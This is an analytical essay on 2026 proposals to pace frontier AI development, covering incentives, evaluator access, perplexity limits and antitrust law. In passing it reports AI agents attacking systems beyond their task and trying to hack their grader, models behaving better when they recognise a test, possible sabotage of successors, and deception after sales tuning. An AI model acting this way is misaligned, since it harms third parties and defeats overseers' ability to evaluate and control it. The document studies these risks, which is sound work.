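Simulated audiences probably exaggerate the reward for lying. A language model that plays a customer never receives the product, asks for a refund or warns a friend, and the simulation has no courts or journalists. Real audiences might also fall for different things. The figures are relative increases, so disinformation could nearly triple and still appear in only a small minority of posts. The experiment gives good reason to check a model for deception after tuning it for sales, but it doesn't show how much deception a real market would produce. Measuring that would take a test with real customers who can find out later that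 a pitch misled them.

### Could competition raise standards?

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has argued for years that competition can also produce a "race to the top". He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that Anthropic had invested early in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, without any immediate commercial benefit. Recruits told other companies they had chosen Anthropic for this reason, and some of those companies built interpretability teams too. Anthropic lost its advantage and had to find another, which Amodei considered a good result.

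Customers could have the same effect. A bank might prefer a model that rarely leaks data or invents facts, and then expect the same from every supplier. Anthropic makes a related claim in its filing, which describes capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. In the earlier stag hunt between two developers, one that is careful alone gets 0 and a careless one gets 3. If better recruits and loyal customers were worth more than 3 to a careful developer, each would be careful whatever its rival did, and neither would need to trust the other.

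Some practices have spread as Amodei's argument predicts. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's policy appeared, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. But governments were also asking for such documents by then, and a framework costs little to write. The interpretability example is more persuasive because research teams are expensive, though the account comes from the head of the company that benefits from it.

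Better evidence would come from studying a costly practice that no government had required. Researchers could check whether rivals adopted it soon after losing recruits or contracts to the company that introduced it, and whether they kept it when it delayed a launch. Job candidates' reasons for declining offers would also help, as would the safety terms in large customers' contracts.

The evidence is mixed. Anthropic has the highest safety grade and a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so a reputation for care is compatible with commercial success. But when its growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, Mowshowitz attributed this largely to disappointing models and an impressive one from OpenAI, which suggests that many customers choose models by performance. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), which announced the December 2025 ratings, reported that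 the top performers were widening their lead over other companies on safety.

Companies that copy a leader's good practices can also copy its weakened promises. The person who led the revision of Anthropic's policy hoped that other developers would make similar changes. That could spread better risk reports, but it could also make it normal to have no commitment to pause. One promise in the new policy does fit Amodei's argument. According to GovAI, Anthropic will match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective than its own and it can adopt them at a similar cost. This would have the opposite effect to OpenAI's clause, which lets a careless rival lower the standard. Outsiders could check whether Anthropic keeps the promise the next time another developer introduces a better safeguard, if they can find out what that safeguard costs.

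## What limits on the pace of AI are developers now proposing?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, arguing that a company that stopped alone would only fall behind. Later that year, people at the leading developers began proposing limits that would apply to all of them at once. By early December the companies had not agreed on how far or how fast AI may advance, but some had let outsiders check on them, published figures they used to keep secret, or delayed parts of their work.

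### A request for tools

On July 28, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A day later it had 1,224, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it.

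The signatories wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can say exactly how much this would speed up progress. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The tools were for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The letter did not ask for a pause, so someone could sign it and still want development to continue at full speed for now.

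Such tools could matter a good deal. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms facing a middle range of danger will slow down together only if each can see soon enough what the other is doing. The signatories acknowledged that no lab is in a position to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If a lab would slow down once it was sure the others would too, its situation is closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma in that headline, and reliable ways of checking might be enough. In a true prisoner's dilemma, the labs would also need penalties.

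The letter may have helped by being public. Staff at each company could see how many people at rival companies wanted the option of slowing down, and that the rivals could see this too. The day after it appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials. He also said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, Axios reports. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but this did not commit them to anything.

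### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

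By pacing he does not mean halting. Companies would go on training models but would take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and called on governments to require it of the others.
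2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The first step makes the second more credible, since a company has little reason to respect a limit if it can't tell whether its rivals do. A company also gives up relatively little by taking the first step, because evaluators don't by themselves slow anything down.

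Amodei thinks a 2023 call for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two of this work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. That depends on how well companies use the time. In the theoretical models discussed in earlier sections, too, slowing down improves safety only if safety work continues.

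### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that Trump has told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four undertakings for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

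1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also ensure that models don't break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
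4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

A company could do everything in the accord and still race to develop AI, because none of the terms limit speed. But a board committee that heard bad news from an auditor would find it harder to claim it didn't know. Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

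The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they acknowledged in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the American approach as self-regulatory.

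The six companies in the accord are to hire outside auditors by December 31 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The Seoul commitments of 2024 showed why dates help, since outsiders could see at once which companies had missed the deadline. It is less clear how useful the auditors will be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the accord's treatment of independent assessments a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a company that sells accredited assessments, so she would gain from stricter requirements, but her worry is reasonable because a company that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one.

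### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers often used to see a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late. Some of the worst things a model could do, such as sabotaging its successor, might happen while only the company is using it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, including whether it monitors every use of the model. A model may also recognize a test and behave better than usual. Apollo Research, which is working to become an embedded evaluator, argues that testing the final version could not have caught the OpenAI incident because the problem arose much earlier in development.

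In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its employees. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two more evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and says evaluators need expertise in frontier models and should hold no equity in the company they assess.

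METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on anything Anthropic had cut.

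Readers therefore have to take much of METR's assessment on trust. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that they shouldn't, because METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such close ties to a client might have to decline the audit. Gyges was writing a month before the access began, and METR's openness about the redactions counts somewhat in its favour. But the point about authority still stands, because METR's access depends on Anthropic's permission, whereas bank supervisors, the precedent Amodei cites, are backed by the state.

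An evaluator embedded in several rival developers could tell each of them that the others were keeping to an agreed pace without revealing how their models worked, which publication can't do. The mediator in one version of the email game similarly informs both players on equal terms. Redactions would matter less here, because the rivals would need only a verdict they trusted.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

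Limiting AI progress requires a way to measure it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Citing Amodei's September essay on the urgency of shared safety measures, he also published OpenAI's scores, although they would give competitors a clearer view of the company's progress.

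Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers promise not to cross "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Each limit would hold until developers understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them, such as a successor to today's practice of reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers would also agree on common tests and on ways to check each other's safety claims. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should begin.

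Altman backed the proposal at once. According to Stanciuc, he had already said at a conference that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. That position is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2025 framework, which lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system. A common limit would give OpenAI less reason to adjust them.

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea in their own essay. They proposed that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They also wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's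 Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports. Their essay does not name an outside verifier or a government overseer.

### How perplexity works

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word or part of a word across an enormous collection of documents. They then train it further, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers and completed tasks. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts unfamiliar text after pretraining alone.

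At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next fragment a probability. Its score depends on the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. Here are two imaginary models given the same three fragments.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability given to the first fragment** | 40% | 50% |
| **Second fragment** | 20% | 25% |
| **Third fragment** | 64% | 80% |
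| **Loss** | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| **Perplexity** | 2.69 | 2.15 |

The loss is the average of −ln(probability). For the newer model, this is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 = 0.77. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the newer model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely fragments. A model that always predicted the next fragment with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

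These losses are close to real ones. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a loss of about 0.99 on a set of the company's own code kept out of training. The Rupture Brief reports that models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76. A small drop in loss can therefore accompany a very large gain in ability, though better training after the first stage accounts for part of the gain.

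Pachocki favours perplexity because he thinks it tracks the source of a model's intelligence. In his view, developers' many techniques mostly harness abilities that come from one simple process, learning to predict (or, equivalently, to compress) a great deal of data. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that perplexity has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also improves on counting computing power, which misses gains in efficiency. By that count, a lab that learned to train the same model with half the chips would appear to have slowed down.

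In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) have already fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. The change may be partly an artifact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern and that OpenAI admits its test text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration.

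Suppose a series of limits were set 0.05 apart. At the recent trend of 0.156 a year, a developer would take nearly four months to get from one limit to the next. If it needed six months to develop the safeguards for the next step, it would have to wait about two months at each limit, but if it needed only three, it would not have to wait.

### What a perplexity limit would miss

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki's article on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called the article a valuable contribution, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be. But he thinks a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push labs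 towards more reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's models illustrate the first problem. GPT-4o and the later reasoning models o1 and o3 had roughly the same loss, but scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses rose from 127 for GPT-4o to 142.5 for o1, according to The Rupture Brief, and 149 for o3, according to Lorica. Reinforcement learning produced much of the gain. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, although they were almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have done little to hold back most of the models OpenAI released before 2026.

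A lab that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into the later stage, reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards a model for high scores, so it can teach the model to get them in ways nobody intended. The agents in the OpenAI incident tried to hack the system grading them.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress, using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a capability index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best such models overall improved by 13.3 points a year. So progress continued at about 52% of the usual rate without any improvement in prediction (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that carries over to the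 leading developers, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

Ivanov isn't sure that it carries over, and the true effect could well be smaller. Nobody was limiting pretraining during those 18 months, so developers had no special reason to concentrate on other work. Still, even a one-third reduction would be a large change for an industry that has never agreed to any reduction.

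In principle, a developer could also game the measure fairly easily. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is. A subtler trick would work with the two imaginary models above. If the developer trained the newer model to spread a fifth of its probability over nonsense, its figures of 50%, 25% and 80% would fall to 40%, 20% and 64%, exactly matching the older model's. The developer could then remove this behavior with further training after the test. An evaluator who watched the training from inside the company would be much more likely to notice than one who received only the score.

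A limit also needs scores that are comparable across labs, but each lab currently tests its models on its own code. Labs also split text into fragments differently. If one model splits a passage into three fragments and another splits it into six, and both assign the whole passage the same probability, the second has half the loss per fragment. This seems the easiest of the problems to fix. Ivanov adjusted for how each model splits text and found that the choice of test material made little difference to the main result. An independent body could keep a secret collection of recent text and test every lab's models on it.

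### Five principles for law and a 14-day wait

Amodei had meanwhile turned to legislation. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law based on five principles. Three would give governments and the public more information about what developers are doing, through risk assessments, tests and audits, and evaluators inside each company. The other two would restrict developers by limiting how fast AI may improve itself and by controlling the pace of frontier development as a whole. The White House accord contains no such restrictions.

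He still rejects a pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Anthropic has taken first steps on its own, which Amodei hopes to formalize over time. It waits 14 days before a new model helps build the next one, and it has accepted a delay in pretraining. If a developer needed 120 days to build each generation and stopped all work during the 14-day wait, its pace would fall by only about 10%, and by less if staff and older models kept working.

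The two-week wait would slow today's progress only a little, but it would matter more if AI began to improve itself very quickly, the runaway process that Amodei fears. The wait would cut the pace in half if a model could build its successor in 14 days, and by 93% if it needed only one day. Because each model could contribute to the next only after two weeks, there could be at most 26 generations a year, however fast the models became. The rule works only if researchers use the two weeks to examine the model, and if the company keeps to it when a rival is gaining on it.

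### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What it would limit | Measure | Who checks | If a company breaks it | In effect by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | Nothing yet; it asks for tools | To be developed | To be developed | Nothing | No |
| Three-step plan, September | Rate of unchecked progress | Not settled | Embedded evaluators | They report it; governments might act | Evaluators at Anthropic |
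| White House accord | No limit on pace; calls for controls and audits | None for pace | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | No legal penalty | Signed; auditors due by December 31 |
| OpenAI's limits | Capability, one step at a time | Perplexity and others; no figures yet | Labs check each other | It has broken a promise | OpenAI has published its scores |
| Five principles for law | Self-improvement and the pace of the frontier | For lawmakers to settle | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Depends on the law | No |
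| Anthropic's own delays | Use of new models to build the next; pretraining | 14 days, for the first | Anthropic, with evaluators on site | Anthropic can change the rule | Yes |

### Whom the limits would favour

Amodei says Anthropic has been accused of "regulatory capture", or shaping rules to suit itself, because it supports regulation. Leading companies do stand to gain from a slower race, and he argues that coordinated pacing would provide more time without sacrificing commercial advantage.

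A limit on speed tends to keep companies in their current order, which favors the leader, while a ceiling lets the others catch up. Suppose the ceiling is a loss of 0.75 on a test where lower is better, and the leader is at 0.76 and its rival at 0.85. At the recent rate of improvement, the leader would reach the ceiling in about three weeks and then have to wait, while its rival would take about eight months to get there. Under OpenAI's proposal, a leading lab could therefore lose much of its lead unless it could quickly show the safeguards that would let it continue.

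The companies have also made some sacrifices already. OpenAI gave competitors useful information when it published its scores, and Anthropic let outsiders see material that it considers too sensitive to publish. These sacrifices are modest for companies of their size, but the companies would be unlikely to make them purely for show.

### No number and no enforcer

Pachocki gave no figure for his proposed limit, so it can't yet stop anyone. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic, which prefers to test capabilities directly, had not named a concrete alternative. Picking a figure is difficult because nobody knows which abilities will appear at a given loss, and a limit that seemed cautious could come too late. Mowshowitz quotes the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

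Pachocki proposes tying each limit to progress in monitoring, so that developers need not foresee every ability their models might gain. But someone then has to decide how much progress is enough, and a lab that is losing money while it waits is a poor judge of its own safeguards. Common tests would help, especially if the labs agreed on them before anyone reached the limit.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and a discussion of whether the law should ban the most dangerous capabilities. Such testing would provide the outside enforcement that the voluntary proposals lack. But testing before release would still miss much of what a developer does with a model internally, where Apollo Research expects some of the worst risks.

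### What a slower pace would cost

Slowing down also delays whatever good AI would do. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. By his account, a year's delay could therefore lead to many more deaths.

He replies that progress will still seem fast and that the extra time could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. As a rough calculation, suppose that AI would bring equal benefits every year for 50 years and that a catastrophe would end them all. A one-year delay would then lose a fiftieth of the benefits, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. People who count the catastrophe itself as a further loss would accept the delay for a smaller reduction. People who think that the danger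 is tiny, or that companies would waste the year, should reject it. The calculation also lets benefits to some people offset losses to others, including those who would die during the delay.

### What one company's first step can do

So far, companies have mostly taken steps alone. The models of racing suggest that such steps achieve little unless rivals see them and respond. Publishing loss figures has drawn such a response once. Pachocki released OpenAI's figures on November 22, and Kaplan released Anthropic's 12 days later, writing that he was "responding in kind".

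OpenAI probably gave up more by pausing in September, but a pause is harder for rivals to match than a graph. They can join one only if they hear about it while it lasts and believe it is real. An on-site evaluator who could confirm the pause on the day it began would make it much easier for another developer to stop too.

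## May competitors lawfully agree, and what of those who stay outside?

A developer can slow down alone without breaking competition law, but an agreement with a rival that both will slow down may itself be illegal in the United States, where most of the companies now proposing limits are based. The race models leave out this problem, since the firms in them can coordinate without legal risk.

### Why a joint slowdown resembles a cartel

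The Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the good they do for competition against the harm. But courts treat a few kinds as illegal per se, condemning them without asking why the parties made them. These include agreements to fix prices and agreements to limit output, since competitors who all sell less can usually charge more.

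Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause has this form, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Good motives might not be a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that it had banned competitive bidding because such bidding would endanger the public, calling this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI developers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't their customers. A company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general who needn't follow federal policy.

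Antitrust law usually treats agreements on safety standards and information sharing more leniently. If developers agree on how to test for a dangerous ability, or tell each other about an accident, each can still decide what to build and when to sell it. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes a joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. It covered only models that were already public, possibly because the companies feared scrutiny if they went further. A federal statute guarantees that joint research ventures will be judged under the rule of reason, but it excludes agreements that restrict output.

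| Arrangement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| One developer decides to wait before using a new model | Legal, because there is no agreement |
| Rivals share test methods and incident reports | Rule of reason |
| Each hires the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a direct pact |
| Rivals promise each other to stay below a common limit | Serious risk of being illegal per se |

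OpenAI's proposal for common limits would probably belong in the last row if the labs adopted it without a law behind it. A pause is most likely to work if the parties commit to it, notify one another, check compliance and penalize cheats, but Felstead points out that these same features establish that an agreement exists. A joint commitment in Margaret Gilbert's sense, which no party can cancel alone, is about the best evidence of an agreement that a plaintiff could have.

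### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs date the alleged agreement largely to September 12, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in agreement. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress would give subscribers less for their money.

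Huamani reported the suit a day after it was filed, when the companies had not yet commented. To win, the plaintiffs have to show that the companies agreed to slow down. Four executives' statements on one day are weak evidence of an agreement, since people can share an opinion without promising each other anything. A plaintiff might see OpenAI's pause that same month as its side of a bargain, even if OpenAI decided on it alone.

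Whatever its merits, such a suit makes coordination harder. Public statements are the easiest way for rivals to reassure one another, but if lawyers can use them as evidence of a conspiracy, executives have a reason to keep quiet. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

### Does safety work need an exemption?

Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay, writing that it would help if the government mediated talks between the labs, or at least agreed to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. These positions are compatible,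 because labs can probably start sharing tests now, while agreeing to a common limit on speed is legally much riskier.

But lawyers' caution affects even the safer kinds of cooperation. Discussions of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's, are one example. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that the forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes his testimony in support of an exemption that its authors helped to design.

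In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby that publishes *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asked a panel of experts whether joint safety slowdowns needed special protection. Most of the panel are former senior officials from the two federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One preferred regulating AI directly. Another thought the engineers' case might prevent the agencies from accepting any loss of competition for the sake of safety, and at least one was open to an exemption. The answers are anonymous, so readers can't tell which experts have AI companies as clients.

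Guidance is quicker to issue than a law and easier to correct. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and are working on new ones. But guidance only indicates what federal officials are likely to do. It doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, so it would not have prevented the September lawsuit. Companies that wanted to share information about cyberattacks had the same difficulty. The agencies announced in 2014 that antitrust law should not prevent such sharing, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed an exemption in 2015.

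In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a similar bill for AI, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would let companies exchange information about certain risks, including help with biological weapons and loss of human control. They could also agree to delay developing, training or releasing a model to reduce those risks, if they first notified the Department of Justice. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for that purpose alone. The government could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall risk. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

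### Would an exemption shelter the leaders?

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). He argued that regulations make it harder for new companies to enter a market, and an exemption would then let the existing ones stop competing with each other. The Trump administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". One of the Chamber's experts recalled how often industries have used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

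Just Security replies that the bill's safeguards make abuse highly unlikely, and that small developers would benefit too, since they can least afford long legal reviews. Ferguson's suspicion also applies more to a speed limit, which tends to preserve the leader's position, than to a ceiling on capability.

One weakness in the bill's safeguards is that the companies' notices to the Department of Justice would be secret by law, so a start-up harmed by a joint delay might never learn its terms. Secrecy makes sense for details that would help an attacker. But a published summary of who had agreed to delay what, and for how long, would answer some of the criticism and show other developers that their rivals were holding back.

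### How a law changes the game

Felstead argues that most of the antitrust problem would disappear if Congress required developers to stop at certain thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. A law would also change their incentives. In the stag hunt between two developers, each gets 4 if both are careful, a careless one gets 3, and one that is careful alone gets 0. If an agreement to be careful also exposed each of them to lawsuits with an expected cost of 2, each would get only 2 when both are careful, less than the 3 for being careless.

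| Legal position | Each gets if both are careful | A careless developer gets | Trust needed to be careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement risks lawsuits | 2 | 3 | No amount is enough |
| Exemption for the agreement | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Law with a penalty of 2 for carelessness | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Law with a penalty of 4 | 4 | −1 | None |

The exemption only restores the stag hunt, in which each developer must still trust the other. A law that binds both developers can remove the need for trust if its penalty is large and reliable enough.

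Congress was considering three major proposals by December 4 but had passed none, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Three states have passed narrower laws, which The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe.

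| Bill or law | What sets it apart | Incentive it changes |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | A dangerous model may earn nothing |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Approval before an advanced model's release | Skipping tests no longer gets a model to market sooner |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Companies pay for more of the harm they cause, and racing can become illegal |
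| California (in force) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Breaking a promise is harder to hide |
| New York (from January 2027) | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Hiding an incident can bring a fine |
| Illinois (from January 2027) | Yearly independent audits, starting in 2028 | False claims are more likely to come out |

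Of these, only the SAFE AI Act would expressly let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The state laws work mainly by giving outsiders information. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. But information can matter more than the fine to a company that would be careful if it knew its rivals were being careful too.

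### What an outsider gains

A national law can bind a domestic company that would rather not join an agreement. SpaceXAI doesn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, for example, and neither do any start-ups. Congress has much less power over a developer in China, which could keep racing while American companies slowed down.

How much such an outsider gains depends on how far behind it starts. Suppose the members of an agreement develop at half speed for a year while the outsider continues at full speed and so gains six months on them. As illustrative values, joining the agreement counts as 0, each month gained is worth 1 to the outsider, and taking the lead is worth another 10. The outsider loses 8 by staying out, perhaps through lost customers and lost access to shared safety research.

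| Outsider's lag at the start | Position after a year | Gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 9 months behind | 6 − 8 = −2 |
| 8 months | 2 months behind | 6 − 8 = −2 |
| 5 months | 1 month ahead | 6 + 10 − 8 = 8 |

The two more distant outsiders do better by joining, while the close one does better by racing. The lag also limits how long the members can go slower without losing their lead. If they move at half speed, a 15-month lead lasts 30 months and a five-month lead lasts 10. If they slowed by a tenth, a five-month lead would last more than four years.

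Real lags have been shrinking. Meserole testified that American models used to be 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones, but that distillation had helped cut that lead to 4 to 6 months. He speaks for companies that want to act together against distillation, but Britain's AI Security Institute has found a similar trend between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. In cyber skills, the open models were 6 to 10 months behind in 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind by mid-2026.

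A slowdown can still be worthwhile when outsiders are only slightly behind. Members can agree to speed up again if an outsider gets close, so the outsider may shorten the slowdown without preventing it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most capable firm, so an outsider adds no danger until it takes the lead.

An outsider that relies on distillation also slows down when the members do. If its speed fell to three quarters, it would gain only three months on them in the year. The outsider that started five months behind would still be two months behind, and it would do better to join. Members could slow it further by letting only trusted customers use their new models at first. But according to Just Security, if several companies have comparable models, access to any one of them could be enough for copying. The outsider's progress would then depend on the least guarded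 model, just as the result in the minimum-effort experiments depended on the lowest number chosen. An agreement to restrict releases could also count as an illegal limit on output.

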